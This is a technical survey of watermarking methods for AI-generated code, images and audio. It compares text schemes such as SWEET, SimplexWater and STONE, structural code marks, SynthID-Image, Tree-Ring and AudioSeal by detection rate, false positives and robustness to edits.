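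The threshold search could produce more false positives than the theory predicts, because it chooses a threshold after counting the green tokens. Gu, Wang and colleagues argue that the search leaves the false positive rate unchanged, but their argument applies to thresholds fixed in advance. A provider would need to measure the false positive rate with the search included.

One of their examples also shows that the extra signal can come from comments. The task was to square or cube certain numbers in a list and add up the results. With the threshold at 0.6, the model wrote a comment before nearly every step, and the program was correct and the detector recognised it. At 0.9 and 1.2, the model wrote only the code.

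Documentation that mixes code and prose is a problem for any single threshold, because a value that suits the code may be far too low for the prose. *CATMark* adjusts the threshold to the context to handle outputs that switch between the two, such as an AI agent's code with its explanations.

### Is entropy the right guide?

Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before it chose a token. A detector also has access to the token the model chose, which may matter more. SWEET and EWD ignore this information, which leads to an objection to entropy weighting in general, that it can overlook strong evidence at predictable positions and overrate moderate evidence at unpredictable ones.

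For example, with the 0.99/0.01 split and δ = 2, the unlikely token appears at about 2.3% of such positions in marked text. It is green 87% of the time when it appears, because it was usually chosen as a result of the bias. The likely token is green only 50.9% of the time, and a free choice among four candidates is green 81% of the time. The unlikely token is therefore slightly better evidence than a free choice, but SWEET would ignore its position and EWD would give it about one fortieth of the weight of a free choice.

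If the detector weighted each token by how often that particular token would be green in marked text, the expected z-score of the 200-token program would rise from 2.8 to about 3.2. This improvement is useful but doesn't change the overall conclusion. The detector would also need the full next-token probabilities, not just a measure of their spread. Errors in those probabilities would matter more, because a token that looks surprising without the prompt may have been entirely predictable with it.

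### Using the shared randomness better

HeavyWater and SimplexWater avoid the access problem because their detector never needs the model's probabilities. Tsur and colleagues start from a structure that nearly all token-level schemes share. At each step, the generator and the detector share a random value s, computed from the key and the preceding tokens, and a table gives every token a score for each value of s. In the green-list scheme, s is the colouring, and a token scores 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red. A designer can improve both the table and the rule for how s influences the choice of token.

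As an example of a better rule, suppose two tokens, A and B, are equally likely, and let s be a number from 1 to 4. Token A scores 1 when s is 1 or 2, and token B scores 1 when s is 1 or 3. The software writes A when s is 2 and B when s is 3. In the other two cases, both tokens have the same score, so it picks one at random. Each token still appears half of the time, so the scheme is distortion-free, but the average score is 0.75 instead of the 0.5 expected in unmarked text. A single layer of SynthID-Text's tournament averages only 0.625 for the same choice, though SynthID-Text uses more than one layer.

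With a full vocabulary and unequal probabilities, finding the best rule is an optimal transport problem, which means matching two distributions to maximise a total score. The software solves it approximately at every token with Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard method.

Each token's scores in the table form a string of zeros and ones, such as 1100 for A and 1010 for B. Where two strings agree, the value of s gives no reason to prefer either token, so a good table makes the strings differ in as many places as possible. In coding theory, the number of places where they differ is called the Hamming distance. Designers of error-correcting codes have long tried to maximise it so that messages remain distinguishable after transmission errors.

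SimplexWater takes its strings from a known solution, the simplex code, which keeps every pair of strings equally far apart. A small example is 000, 011, 101 and 110, where any two strings differ in two places out of three. For a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, the proportion falls to just over one half. Random strings differ about as much on average, but some pairs are more alike than others. Tsur and colleagues prove that no other table of zeros and ones guarantees a better worst-case result on predictable text.

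HeavyWater draws its scores from a continuous distribution instead of using only 0 and 1. Aaronson's scheme is the special case in which that distribution is the Gumbel distribution. Tsur and colleagues prove that, for predictable text, detection depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how often it produces very high scores. When the next token is nearly certain, a distortion-free scheme can choose the unlikely token only rarely. It should do so only when that token's score is exceptionally high, because this gives the detector the most evidence. HeavyWater therefore uses a distribution with a heavier tail than Aaronson's.

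In their comparison, HeavyWater balanced detection and distortion better than Aaronson's scheme, and SimplexWater beat the other schemes that score tokens 0 or 1, including the green-list scheme. They measured distortion by cross-entropy, which compares the text with the model's predictions and, like perplexity, does not show whether a program runs. In principle, a distortion-free scheme leaves average pass@1 unchanged. HeavyWater and SimplexWater also have an optional setting that favours high-scoring tokens further, but that guarantee no longer holds when it is used.

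The theory assumes an independent random value for every token, but in practice the values repeat whenever the preceding tokens do. Heavy-tailed scores could make this problem worse. If a sequence in a human-written program got a high score by chance, that score would count again each time the sequence repeated, unless the detector counted each sequence only once.

### Balancing the green list

The ordinary green-list scheme assigns colours without using token probabilities. When only two tokens are likely, both get the same colour half of the time, and the bias then has no effect on the choice between them. SSG, which Gu, Du and Grundy proposed in April 2026, balances the split by token probability so that the likely tokens don't all end up on the same list.

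The possible gain is easy to work out for an idealised split that always puts half of the plausible candidates on each list. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2:

| | Random split | Balanced split |
|---|---|---|
| Green share, four equal candidates | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| Green share, 0.99/0.01 | 51.7% | 53.4% |
| Tokens for an expected z of 4, 0.99/0.01 | 13,800 | 3,450 |
| Expected z of the 200-token program | 1.3 | 1.9 |
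| Chance of the unlikely token, 0.99/0.01 | 2.3% | 3.5% |

Balancing doubles the signal at a nearly forced position and reduces the required length by a factor of four. But it also selects the unlikely token more often, as the last row shows. Among the 180 nearly forced tokens, the expected number of unlikely ones rises from 4.1 to 6.4. A balanced scheme therefore still needs some protection for forced tokens, such as SWEET's threshold. If it marked and counted only the 20 free tokens, the expected z-score would be 3.4. Balancing has no effect where the model is certain of the next token.

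WaterMod, the scheme by Park and colleagues, achieves a similar balance by ranking the tokens by probability and assigning them to lists in turn, so that the two most likely tokens are always on different lists. With more than two lists, it can also carry a message, because the list that the software favours at each step can stand for a digit.

When the split depends on the model's probabilities, the detector relies more on the model. A detector for a balanced scheme can get a token's colour wrong if it has the wrong probabilities, whereas an EWD detector with the wrong entropy still gets the colour right but gives the token the wrong weight. A missing prompt could therefore do more harm to a balanced scheme than to EWD.

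### Detection at a low false positive rate

At a 1% false positive rate, EWD has the highest detection rates on code in these tests, with 46.6% on HumanEval and 56.7% on MBPP. StarCoder generated the code for these two results, and the detector had the original prompts. The better-known results, including SWEET's 83.5% on HumanEval and Invisible Entropy's 78.7%, allow a false positive rate of up to 5%.

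Even the 1% figures are rough. HumanEval has only 164 human-written solutions, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm, and the detection threshold depends on the one or two human programs with the highest scores. A different set of solutions could change the threshold and therefore the detection rate.

Results also depend on the kind of text. *EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tuned eight watermarking methods on a common dataset, then compared them on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. The methods still performed inconsistently across the levels, and the trade-off between detection and quality varied by task.

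StarCoder was released in 2023 and solves about a third of the HumanEval problems. Current models' solutions are probably more predictable, so watermarks in them may be even harder to detect.

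## Can the mark be placed in the structure of a program, and does it survive editing?

A programmer can usually write the same program in many ways, and the choice among them can carry a watermark. In tests, such marks identified Python files of about 40 lines without error. But they depend on names, comments and small constructs, which developers and their tools change all the time.

### One function, written two ways

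This Python function counts the items in a list that exceed a limit:

```python
def count_over(item_list, max_size):
    total_count = 0
    for x in item_list:
        if x > max_size:
            total_count = total_count + 1
    return total_count
```

The next one does the same:

```python
def count_over(itemList, max_size):
    TotalCount = 0
    for x in itemList:
        if max_size < x:
            TotalCount += 1
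    return TotalCount
```

Suppose the watermarking software can write each of the three longer names in any of four styles (`total_count`, `totalCount`, `TotalCount` or `TOTAL_COUNT`). Each name then carries 2 bits, so the three names carry 6. The direction of the comparison and the form of the addition carry one bit each, which brings the total to 8 bits, or 256 versions of the function.

If the function also began by setting three unrelated variables, it could set them in any of six orders, which would add 2.6 bits. A comment can be worded as freely as any other sentence. Variable names offer more choice in their words than in their style. *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* (2023) proposed marking them because the supply of possible names is almost unlimited and changing a name doesn't affect how the program runs.

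If the key selects one of the 256 versions at random and the detector flags only that one, the false positive rate is 1 in 256, or 0.4%. Eight free choices are therefore enough to mark a function so short that a green-list detector would almost certainly miss it. But without the watermark, a model would nearly always write something like the first version. The scheme gets its extra choice by writing programs the model would rarely have written, so it distorts the output while trying to preserve what the program does.

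Readers of the code may notice the mark, since few Python programmers would mix three naming styles in one function. *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (2023) gives an example in which the software renames a counter from `pos` to `circular`, which doesn't describe the counter's purpose.

Edits that look equivalent can also change what a program does. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is harmless with numbers but changes the result when `a` and `b` are text. Renaming `max_size` breaks any other code that passes the value by that name.

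### Marking finished code

Software can make these changes after the model has finished, without access to the model. The four naming styles in the example come from Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, who combine them with eight pairs of equivalent constructs. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The software turns a four-character model name, such as "gpt4", into 24 bits and adds at least 8 check bits.
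2. It finds every place in the program where it can choose a naming style or a construct.
3. A secret key assigns these places to the bits, so that in a longer file several places carry the same bit.
4. The software rewrites each place to match its bit.
5. The detector reads the places back, takes a majority vote for each bit and uses the check bits to repair ties and errors.

The scheme needs room for at least 32 bits. In the smallest group of files that Choi and colleagues tested, the average file had 42 lines and room for 35 bits. In the largest group, the average file had 463 lines and room for 202 bits, which is less than half a bit per line. The detector recovered the name from all 1,750 marked files and raised no false alarms on the unmarked versions. All the marked files still parsed as valid Python, but parsing does not show whether the programs still give the right answers.

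The stated false positive rate of one in 2²⁴, about one in 17 million, assumes that unmarked code produces random bits. Conventional Python doesn't, because the usual naming style always encodes two zeros, so a provider should avoid a name whose code is mostly zeros.

*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses both names and equivalent constructs, so that each can back up the other. The researchers criticise earlier schemes that tie each bit to a single change, because undoing that change destroys the bit. MATRIX instead groups several places in the program and counts the group as a 1 if enough of them have been rewritten. Detection accuracy averaged 99.20%, and at most 0.14% of programs stopped working. MATRIX could mark about twice as many of the short HumanEval and MBPP programs as ACW, an older scheme that often had nothing to rewrite.

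### Marking by grammatical role

A generator can also use a program's structure to decide which tokens to mark as it writes. *CodeIP* (Guan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds a small neural network to a green-list scheme. The network predicts the grammatical type of the next token, such as a keyword or a name, and the software favours tokens of that type. In the paper's example, the watermark alone would have put a colon after `for i`, where Python requires `in`. The scheme carries a 20-bit message, which the detector recovered from 95% of 200-token outputs on average across five languages.

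A grammatical program can still be wrong, since `return True` and `return False` are equally grammatical. Guan and colleagues measured the quality of CodeIP's output by its similarity to reference code, because their collection had no tests. When *Marking Code Without Breaking It* reran CodeIP on problems with tests, detection was excellent, with an AUROC of at least 0.945, but pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt, was between 0% and 9.3%.

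STONE, the paper's own scheme, first draws a token in the usual way. If the token is a keyword, type, operator, delimiter or whitespace, STONE keeps it. Otherwise, it adds the green-list bias and draws again. The detector counts only the tokens outside those categories, so it doesn't need the model. Detection on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, took 4.6 seconds, compared with 34.7 seconds for SWEET, which has to recalculate entropy. STONE's AUROC on that benchmark was 0.777, against 0.710 for SWEET and 0.523 for the ordinary green-list scheme, and slightly more of its programs worked.

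Later tests of STONE were less favourable. Choi and colleagues corrected three errors in its published software, one of which gave every position the same green list. The corrected version detected 42.8% of marked HumanEval+ programs at a 1% false positive rate, even with a stronger bias than the original test used. Leaving syntax tokens unmarked protects the program, but a short function may then have too few other tokens for detection.

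The Grammar-Driven Watermark of July 2026 is a compromise between marking everything and excluding syntax. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) replaces CodeIP's neural network with a formal grammar. At each step, a parser works out which tokens could legally come next, and the watermark adds a bias only to the green tokens among them. Names and values get twice the bias of keywords and symbols, and twice the weight in detection. Generation took 14% longer than without a watermark.

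Yu and colleagues compared the schemes by varying the strength of each watermark and averaging its F1 score over a shared range of pass@1. The new method had the highest average in every setting, though sometimes only slightly. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on HumanEval, it averaged 0.811, compared with 0.805 for CodeIP and 0.745 for the ordinary green-list scheme. With beam search, a decoding method that looks for the most probable sequence, it averaged 0.847, compared with 0.832 for the green-list scheme.

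Doubling the bias on names makes wrong names more likely, and the grammar can't prevent this because a wrong name can still be grammatical. Once a name has been chosen, later uses have to repeat it. If the right name has a probability of 0.99 at a later use and a wrong but grammatical one has 0.01, doubling the bias from 2 to 4 raises the average chance of the wrong name from 2.3% to 9.4%. A scheme that distinguished the first use of a name from later ones could avoid many of these errors.

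*CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of adjacent tokens, instead of a grammar, to choose which tokens to mark. It lists "cue" tokens, which are followed by many different tokens in a large collection of text. The generator marks only the token after a cue, and the detector counts only those tokens, so the detector needs the secret list but not the model. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, pass@1 on HumanEval was 51.2%, compared with 53.0% without a watermark, a difference of three problems out of 164. The AUROC was 0.772, slightly above EWD's 0.750.

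### Choosing between whole programs

Le and colleagues go further and have the generator choose between complete answers. They argue that a token-by-token scheme underuses the choice available in constrained tasks, because it commits to one beginning without using the other ways the answer could have started. The total entropy is the same either way, but a detector that scores the whole answer avoids the noise from forced tokens.

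SeqMark uses a second model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A key divides the embedding space into accepted and rejected regions, and the generator keeps drawing answers until one falls in an accepted region. Earlier schemes of this type fail on constrained tasks because all the good answers mean nearly the same thing and fall in the same region. If that region is rejected, the generator has to return a bad answer or an unmarked one.

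SeqMark therefore draws 50 likely answers to the prompt, averages their embeddings and subtracts that average from the embedding of each new answer. This removes what the answers have in common and leaves their differences, so good answers spread over many regions. Le and colleagues call the idea semantic differentiation.

On MBPP programs from CodeLlama-7B, SeqMark's F1 score was 80.7%, compared with 70.2% for SWEET. Its pass@1 was 33.6%, almost the same as the unmarked model's 33.8%. However, its false positive rate is a serious weakness. The detector found 86% of marked programs, but only 76% of the programs it flagged were marked. With equal numbers of marked and human programs, this means it flagged about 27% of the human ones.

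A high false positive rate is hard to avoid for a single function, because the detector checks only whether the answer falls in an accepted region, and human code can fall there by chance. On translated passages of 8 to 10 sentences, where each sentence gives separate evidence, SeqMark detected every marked passage at a 1% false positive rate. A long program might give similar evidence if each function were marked separately, but Le and colleagues did not test this. The detector also needs the prompt and the model, or a second network trained to estimate the average.

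### What routine edits do to the mark

If a choice doesn't affect how a program behaves, somebody can change it later without breaking the program. Software teams make such changes routinely. A formatter rearranges spaces and line breaks. A linter, which checks code against a set of style rules, may replace `== None` with `is None` or flag a name like `TotalCount`. Developers rename variables when their purpose changes, and refactor code, reorganising it without changing what it does.

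Reformatting harms structural marks less than other edits do. Choi and colleagues read their mark from the syntax tree, a representation of the program that leaves out spacing and comments, so a formatter cannot affect it. Reformatting can damage a token-based mark, because spaces and line breaks can be tokens and are also inputs to the hash that colours the next token.

Renaming a variable can affect a token-based mark at more positions than the name itself occupies. Suppose the name is a single token that appears ten times in a 200-token function. If the hash uses one preceding token, a new name can change the colours at 20 positions. If the hash uses four, as in the SynthID-Text experiments, it can affect 50 positions, a quarter of the function.

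*Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) measured such losses for the ordinary green-list scheme. The detector found the watermark in fewer than 30% of single functions even before editing, so the researchers tested three functions together. The table compares their results with later ones. Rates can be compared within each study but not directly between studies, because the studies used different programs and false positive rates.

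| Study and scheme | Edit | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues, green-list | Five variables renamed | 79% | 57% |
| | Five print statements added | 79% | 58% |
| | Five statements wrapped in error handling | 79% | 22% |
| Lin and colleagues, SWEET | Comments and explanations removed | 87% | 16% |
| Lin and colleagues, Code Acrostic | Comments and explanations removed | 85% | 35% |
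| Choi and colleagues, names and constructs | Four variables renamed | 100% | 98% |
| | Eight variables renamed | 100% | 2% |
| | Order changed in every sum or similar operation | 100% | 42% |

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that much of the reported success on code comes from the ordinary prose that accompanies it. In their example, the model followed the function with a paragraph explaining how it works, which a developer would probably not copy into a project. When that kind of text was removed, EWD's detection rate fell from 87% to 21%. *MCGMark* (2024) avoids comments and whitespace for this reason, which leaves it fewer places to mark.

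Choi and colleagues' results in the table are for the smallest files, which had about 12 variables each, so eight renames changed two thirds of the variables. The mark survived better in longer files. With more check bits and files of about 94 lines, the detector still recovered 97.6% of the names after eight renames. Changing the order in every sum cut the rate to 82% even in the 463-line files, because this one type of choice supplies a large share of the places used for the mark. A linter that enforced a single order would probably do less harm than this test, since many places would already have the required form. But a linter might also enforce several other rules, and the study changed only one type of construct per test.

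The ACW scheme marks code by applying 45 standard improvements, and its detector checks whether applying them again would change anything. Because the mark has no redundancy, editing can destroy it. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the detector recognised every marked file in the smallest group, but none after any single type of edit. It might also flag code from someone who ran the same improvements themselves.

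The Grammar-Driven Watermark still scored higher than the other schemes after each of the seven edits that Yu and colleagues tried, but its average F1 score fell too, from 0.869 to 0.837 after renaming, 0.736 after removing comments and 0.704 after changing the program's loops. The last two losses may be larger than they look, because a detector that flags every program has an F1 score of 0.667 when half of the programs are marked, and many of the scores after editing are just above that.

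AI models now do much of this refactoring. Choi and colleagues asked five models to refactor marked files without changing their behaviour. The mark survived in 0% to 1.6% of files refactored by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and two Qwen coding models, and in 32.8% of those refactored by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often left some of the original names in place. The paper also proves that no mark of this type can survive if the new program depends only on the old one's behaviour. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real models, because they also read the old names and constructs, but the strong models kept too few of the marked choices for the detector to recover the mark.

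*Marking Code Without Breaking It* tested similar edits on STONE's token-based mark, which lost less but was weaker to begin with. On HumanEval+, its AUROC fell from 0.777 to 0.664 after a commercial service refactored the code, and to 0.600 after GPT-4o paraphrased it. On MBPP+, it fell from 0.982 to 0.907 and 0.824, respectively. SWEET's AUROC fell below 0.5, worse than chance, on MBPP+ after each edit.

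Developers may also keep only part of what a model writes. When Guan and colleagues cut half of each output from Code Llama, CodeIP's recovery rate fell from 86% to 51% for Go programs, but only from 100% to 87% for JavaScript. Someone can also remove a mark deliberately.

Minification and compilation change a program more than any of these edits. A minifier prepares JavaScript for the web by removing comments and unnecessary spaces and shortening most local names to a letter or two, which removes any mark in naming styles. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. It discards comments and layout, usually drops local names from a finished product, and often produces identical instructions for `x > max_size` and `max_size < x`. Choi and colleagues, Suresh and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues tested neither process. Their detectors work on source code, so an investigator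 with only the compiled program would first have to reconstruct the source, and that could not restore choices the compiler had erased.

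## Why do images and audio leave more room for a watermark?

Images and recordings consist of a great many numbers, and software can change nearly all of them slightly without anyone seeing or hearing a difference. The software can therefore add a watermark after the model has finished, however predictable the output was.

In an ordinary colour image, each pixel has three values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Changing a red value from 120 to 121 gives almost the same colour. Tokens can't be changed in such small steps, because the next entry in a model's vocabulary after `True` may be an unrelated word, and swapping in a related token such as `False` can reverse what a program does.

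Suppose an image model always answers a certain prompt with exactly the same picture of a forest. No distortion-free scheme could mark that picture, just as none could mark the list of the first ten primes. But software can add a faint pattern to the finished file without visibly changing the picture. By the measure used in the general limit on watermarks, this distorts the output completely, because every marked file differs from the one the model produced, so the limit allows perfect detection. The distortion does almost no harm, since people care how a picture looks and rarely about its exact pixel values.

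### From millions of bits to a few hundred

The raw size of an image is the number of colour channels times the width, the height and the number of bits per value. A 1024 × 1024 colour image with 8 bits per value therefore contains

3 × 1024 × 1024 × 8 = 25,165,824 bits

or about 3 megabytes. Ten seconds of speech, in one channel with 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, contain 2,560,000 bits. Ten seconds of CD-quality stereo contain about 14 million.

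A watermark can use only a fraction of this, because the marked version has to look like the original. Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, calculated how large that fraction could be. They measured similarity by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / average squared change)

At 42 decibels, a typical value has moved by about 2 steps out of 255. A simple scheme for a plain grey image shifts each value by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Choosing among five shifts encodes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, per value, so a 256 × 256 image can hold 456,509 bits. By the same calculation, the 1024 × 1024 image can hold about 7.3 million bits, more than a quarter of its raw size.

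Ordinary use would destroy such a message. JPEG compression rounds away fine variations that the eye hardly notices, which are exactly where this scheme stores its message. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Cropping moves the remaining pixels to new positions, so the detector can no longer match each value to its part of the message. A robust watermark has to spread each bit over many pixels, in patterns that compression tends to keep. One version of Google DeepMind's image watermark carries 136 bits in a 512 × 512 image, or one bit for about every 5,800 colour values.

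The detector also has to work without the original image. If two originals were nearly identical, different messages could turn them into the same marked file. Petrov and colleagues estimate that avoiding this reduces the capacity of a 256 × 256 image by about 10,000 bits, which is small compared with the total.

They then calculated how many bits such an image could carry if the watermark had to survive one particular edit. Their most cautious estimates, again at 42 decibels, were about 26,000 bits for the strongest compression they considered, 14,700 for a 30-degree rotation and 904 for the harshest crop. They worked these out for 16 × 16 images, using a simplified form of JPEG, and scaled them up. A real watermark must survive many kinds of edit, often one after another, so its limit could be lower.

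Even so, most systems carry only 100 to 200 bits. To find out why, Petrov and colleagues took Video Seal, a leading system with a 256-bit version, and retrained it on a much easier task, hiding a watermark in a single grey image that would not be edited. It could hide 512 bits, but at 1,024 bits it recovered only 90% of them. A far simpler linear model hid 2,048 bits without an error. The present limit therefore seems to come largely from the design of the neural networks.

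Chunky Seal, a larger version of Video Seal trained with the usual requirements for quality and robustness, carries 1,024 bits in a 256 × 256 image. Its image quality is about the same as Video Seal's, but the network that adds the mark is about 90 times larger. It recovers 98.8% of the bits after JPEG compression and 98.3% after moderate cropping. About 12 of the 1,024 bits are wrong after compression, so a provider would have to use part of the payload for error correction.

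Better engineering cannot increase the room in a short program in the same way, because the program's entropy limits every distortion-free scheme.

### SynthID-Image: an encoder and a decoder trained together

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses to watermark its AI-generated images. The system adds the watermark to the finished image and needs no information about the model or the prompt. It has little in common with SynthID-Text, despite the name. By October 2025, it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

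The system consists of two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. In outline, training works as follows:

1. The encoder takes an image and returns a slightly altered copy.
2. The software applies a random edit, such as a rotation, a crop or compression, to marked and unmarked images.
3. The decoder tries to tell which of the edited images carry the mark.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, while limiting how far the marked copy may differ visibly from the original.

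The networks learn which patterns survive the edits. To carry a payload, the encoder also receives a string of bits, which the decoder has to recover. Google DeepMind treats detecting the mark and reading the payload as separate tasks, so the decoder can still recognise the mark when the message is damaged.

The three aims conflict. A more visible mark is easier to detect and can hold more bits, while a longer message is harder to read after the image is edited. Automatic measures such as PSNR miss some obvious flaws, so human judges gave 10,000 ratings for each system, half on marked images and half on unmarked ones. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, added the fewest visible flaws of the systems tested.

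A green-list detector can calculate its false positive rate from the rules of chance, but a neural decoder has no such formula. Gowal and colleagues set the threshold by testing large numbers of unmarked images. They allowed an average of one false alarm per 1,000 images under the most severe edits, a standard ten times stricter than the 1% common in tests on code. SynthID-O then gave these results on 10,000 photographs:

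| Type of edit | Detected, random strength | Detected, most severe | Payload bits correct, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.93% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 97.63% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.49% |
| Spatial, such as rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 99.77% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 89.46% |

Under the most severe combinations, an average of 14 of the 136 payload bits are wrong, but the decoder still detects the mark in 98% of the marked images. A provider can therefore often tell that an image carries its mark even when it cannot read the payload.

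The best competing system detected 90.6% of marked images on average, and several others failed on spatial edits. StegaStamp, an older system that leaves more visible traces, detected all marked images after noise or a loss of quality but only about 15% after the most severe spatial edits. Google DeepMind chose the edits and ran the comparison, which may favour its own system. All the test images were photographs, so the results are weak evidence about logos or diagrams.

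Adding the mark afterwards also makes the system easier to run. One decoder can serve every image model that Google releases, and the payload can distinguish between models. The disadvantage is that the mark always changes the image a little.

### Tree-Ring: a pattern in the starting noise

Some image watermarks use the model's own randomness during generation, much as Aaronson's scheme does for text. A diffusion model, the most common image generator when these methods appeared, starts from an array of random numbers, called noise, and removes the noise step by step to produce a picture. A different starting array gives a different picture for the same prompt.

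*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) puts the mark in that array. The software applies a Fourier transform, which describes the array as a sum of waves. It writes a secret pattern near the centre of the transform, where the longest waves are, and converts the result back into an array. The model then makes a picture from this array in the usual way. To check a picture, the owner runs the diffusion process in reverse to recover an approximation of the starting array, then looks for the pattern. In one version, the pattern is a set of concentric rings, which look the same after a rotation.

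Tree-Ring's pattern influences the whole composition, so the picture does not need a separate layer of altered pixels. But detection requires the image model and is slower than a single pass through a decoder. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) classes Tree-Ring as zero-bit, meaning it is a yes/no mark, and *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that its detector can tell only a small number of keys apart. An attacker can also estimate the pattern and forge it by comparing the averages of many marked and unmarked images.

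Later methods put longer messages in the noise, and some leave the distribution of images unchanged. Gowal and colleagues warn that watermarking during generation can reduce the variety of a model's images, which is very hard to test for.

Stable Signature, also from 2023, instead retrains the component that turns the model's internal representation into pixels, so that every picture the model generates contains the mark. In a comparison in *ONRW* (2026), Stable Signature's images were more prone to blurred faces and distorted lettering.

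A mark in the starting noise needs a prompt that allows many different pictures. Most prompts do. For example, a request for a red apple on a table doesn't specify the lighting, the angle or the grain of the wood. But a request for a plain white square leaves almost nothing open, so many starting arrays would lead to the same square, and the detector could hardly work out which one the model had used. A text watermark has the same problem on a forced token.

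### AudioSeal: finding the marked seconds

Audio watermarks can exploit a limit of human hearing called auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one of similar pitch. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, which uses a neural network to produce a faint signal that follows the loudness of the speech, then adds that signal to the recording.

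A second network, the detector, estimates the probability that each audio sample carries the mark. At 16,000 samples per second, a ten-second clip gets 160,000 estimates. To teach the detector where a mark begins and ends, the researchers replaced random parts of the marked training clips with the original recording, silence or a different clip. They trained the two networks together and applied filters, noise and other edits during training, as in SynthID-Image.

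One test of the audio watermark AudioSeal used ten-second clips with a single second marked. The score was the overlap between the marked part and the part the detector flagged, divided by the total stretch the two covered. AudioSeal scored 0.99 out of 1, while WavMark, an earlier system that slides a one-second window along the recording, scored 0.35. Locating the mark is useful when someone has replaced a few words in a genuine recording with a cloned voice. Text watermarks cannot pick out a few words in this way.

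AudioSeal can also carry 16 bits, enough for 65,536 different messages, but reading the message is less reliable than detecting the watermark. San Roman and colleagues simulated a company with 10,000 model versions and tested five-second clips after a range of edits. The detector flagged the clip and identified the right version for 56% of clips. Of the clips it flagged, it attributed 12% to the wrong version.

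Audio watermarks can also carry longer messages. *LambdaMark* (2026) tested messages of 16, 32 and 48 bits and found similar robustness at all three lengths, though the longer ones slightly reduced sound quality.

#### Ordinary edits

Conventional compression does little harm to audio watermarks. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) tested three-second clips carrying 16-bit messages. AudioSeal's detector recovered the complete message from every clip after MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second, a low rate even for speech, and after AAC compression at 64 kilobits per second.

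Cropping affects some audio watermarks far more than others. When *CRAW* (2026) removed 95% of each clip, its own 10-bit watermark had an F1 score of about 0.99 whichever part remained, while WavMark scored below 0.05. AudioSeal scored 0.995 in two of the three cropping tests but only 0.10 in the third, where the crop was at the front.

Changing the speed is more damaging because it shifts the timing of the whole signal. In *NeuMark*, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) varied the speed between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original. AudioSeal's detection score fell to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, and only 52% of its message bits were right. San Roman and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy at 1.25 times the speed. Different scoring methods may explain part of the gap. San Roman and colleagues chose the best threshold for each edit after seeing the results, which a provider can't do without knowing how a clip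 was edited. Wu and colleagues averaged the detector's raw probabilities, so a detector that gave low values to all clips would score badly even if it still gave marked clips higher values than unmarked ones.

Changing the pitch does even more damage. *SoK* (2025), a review of audio watermarks, reports that a pitch shift can remove the watermark of every scheme it tested while the recording still sounds good.

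Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds background noise and echo and filters out some frequencies. Brulec and colleagues tested these effects separately, without re-recording the clips. AudioSeal's detection rate was 99.8% with an echo but only 52% with white noise at a hundredth of the speech's power. Their own system, DeltaMark, detected 99.7% of marked clips with that noise, but it also flagged 15% of unmarked ones.

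### Heavily compressed speech

Neural codecs are a more serious problem than MP3. They use a neural network to reduce sound to a short sequence of codes and then synthesise a new recording from them. An uncompressed recording at 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample takes 384 kilobits per second, which the neural codec EnCodec can reduce to 6 or less. Many speech generators also rely on neural codecs.

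Brulec and colleagues explain that watermarks and codecs work against each other. A watermark changes details that listeners do not notice, and a codec saves space by discarding such details. At 6 kilobits per second, a three-second clip still takes 18,000 bits, far more than a 16-bit message needs, but the codec uses them to encode what people can hear.

DeltaMark therefore adds its pattern to the codec's internal representation of the sound and lets the codec turn the result back into audio. Training finds patterns that the codec treats as part of the recording. The table shows how often the detectors found the mark in three-second clips, and how often they also read all 16 bits correctly:

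| EnCodec, kilobits per second | AudioSeal: mark found | AudioSeal: message read | DeltaMark: mark found | DeltaMark: message read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 65.0% | 99.9% | 84.0% |
| 12 | 97.9% | 19.8% | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 6 | 60.5% | 0.1% | 92.5% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 41.5% | 0.0% | 54.6% | 4.1% |
| 1.5 | 26.9% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

AudioSeal's false positive rate rose as well, from 0.5% at the highest rate to 7.6% at the lowest, so its last two detection rates look better than they are. WavMark detected no watermarks at any of these settings.

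DeltaMark gains its robustness by giving up some sound quality. It scored 3.32 on PESQ, a standard speech-quality scale where higher is better, compared with 4.48 for AudioSeal. Much of that loss comes from the codec, since clips passed through it without a watermark scored only 3.89. DeltaMark's robustness also depends on which codec is used. Its detection rate was 6.9% with TiCodec, which Brulec and colleagues had not used in training.

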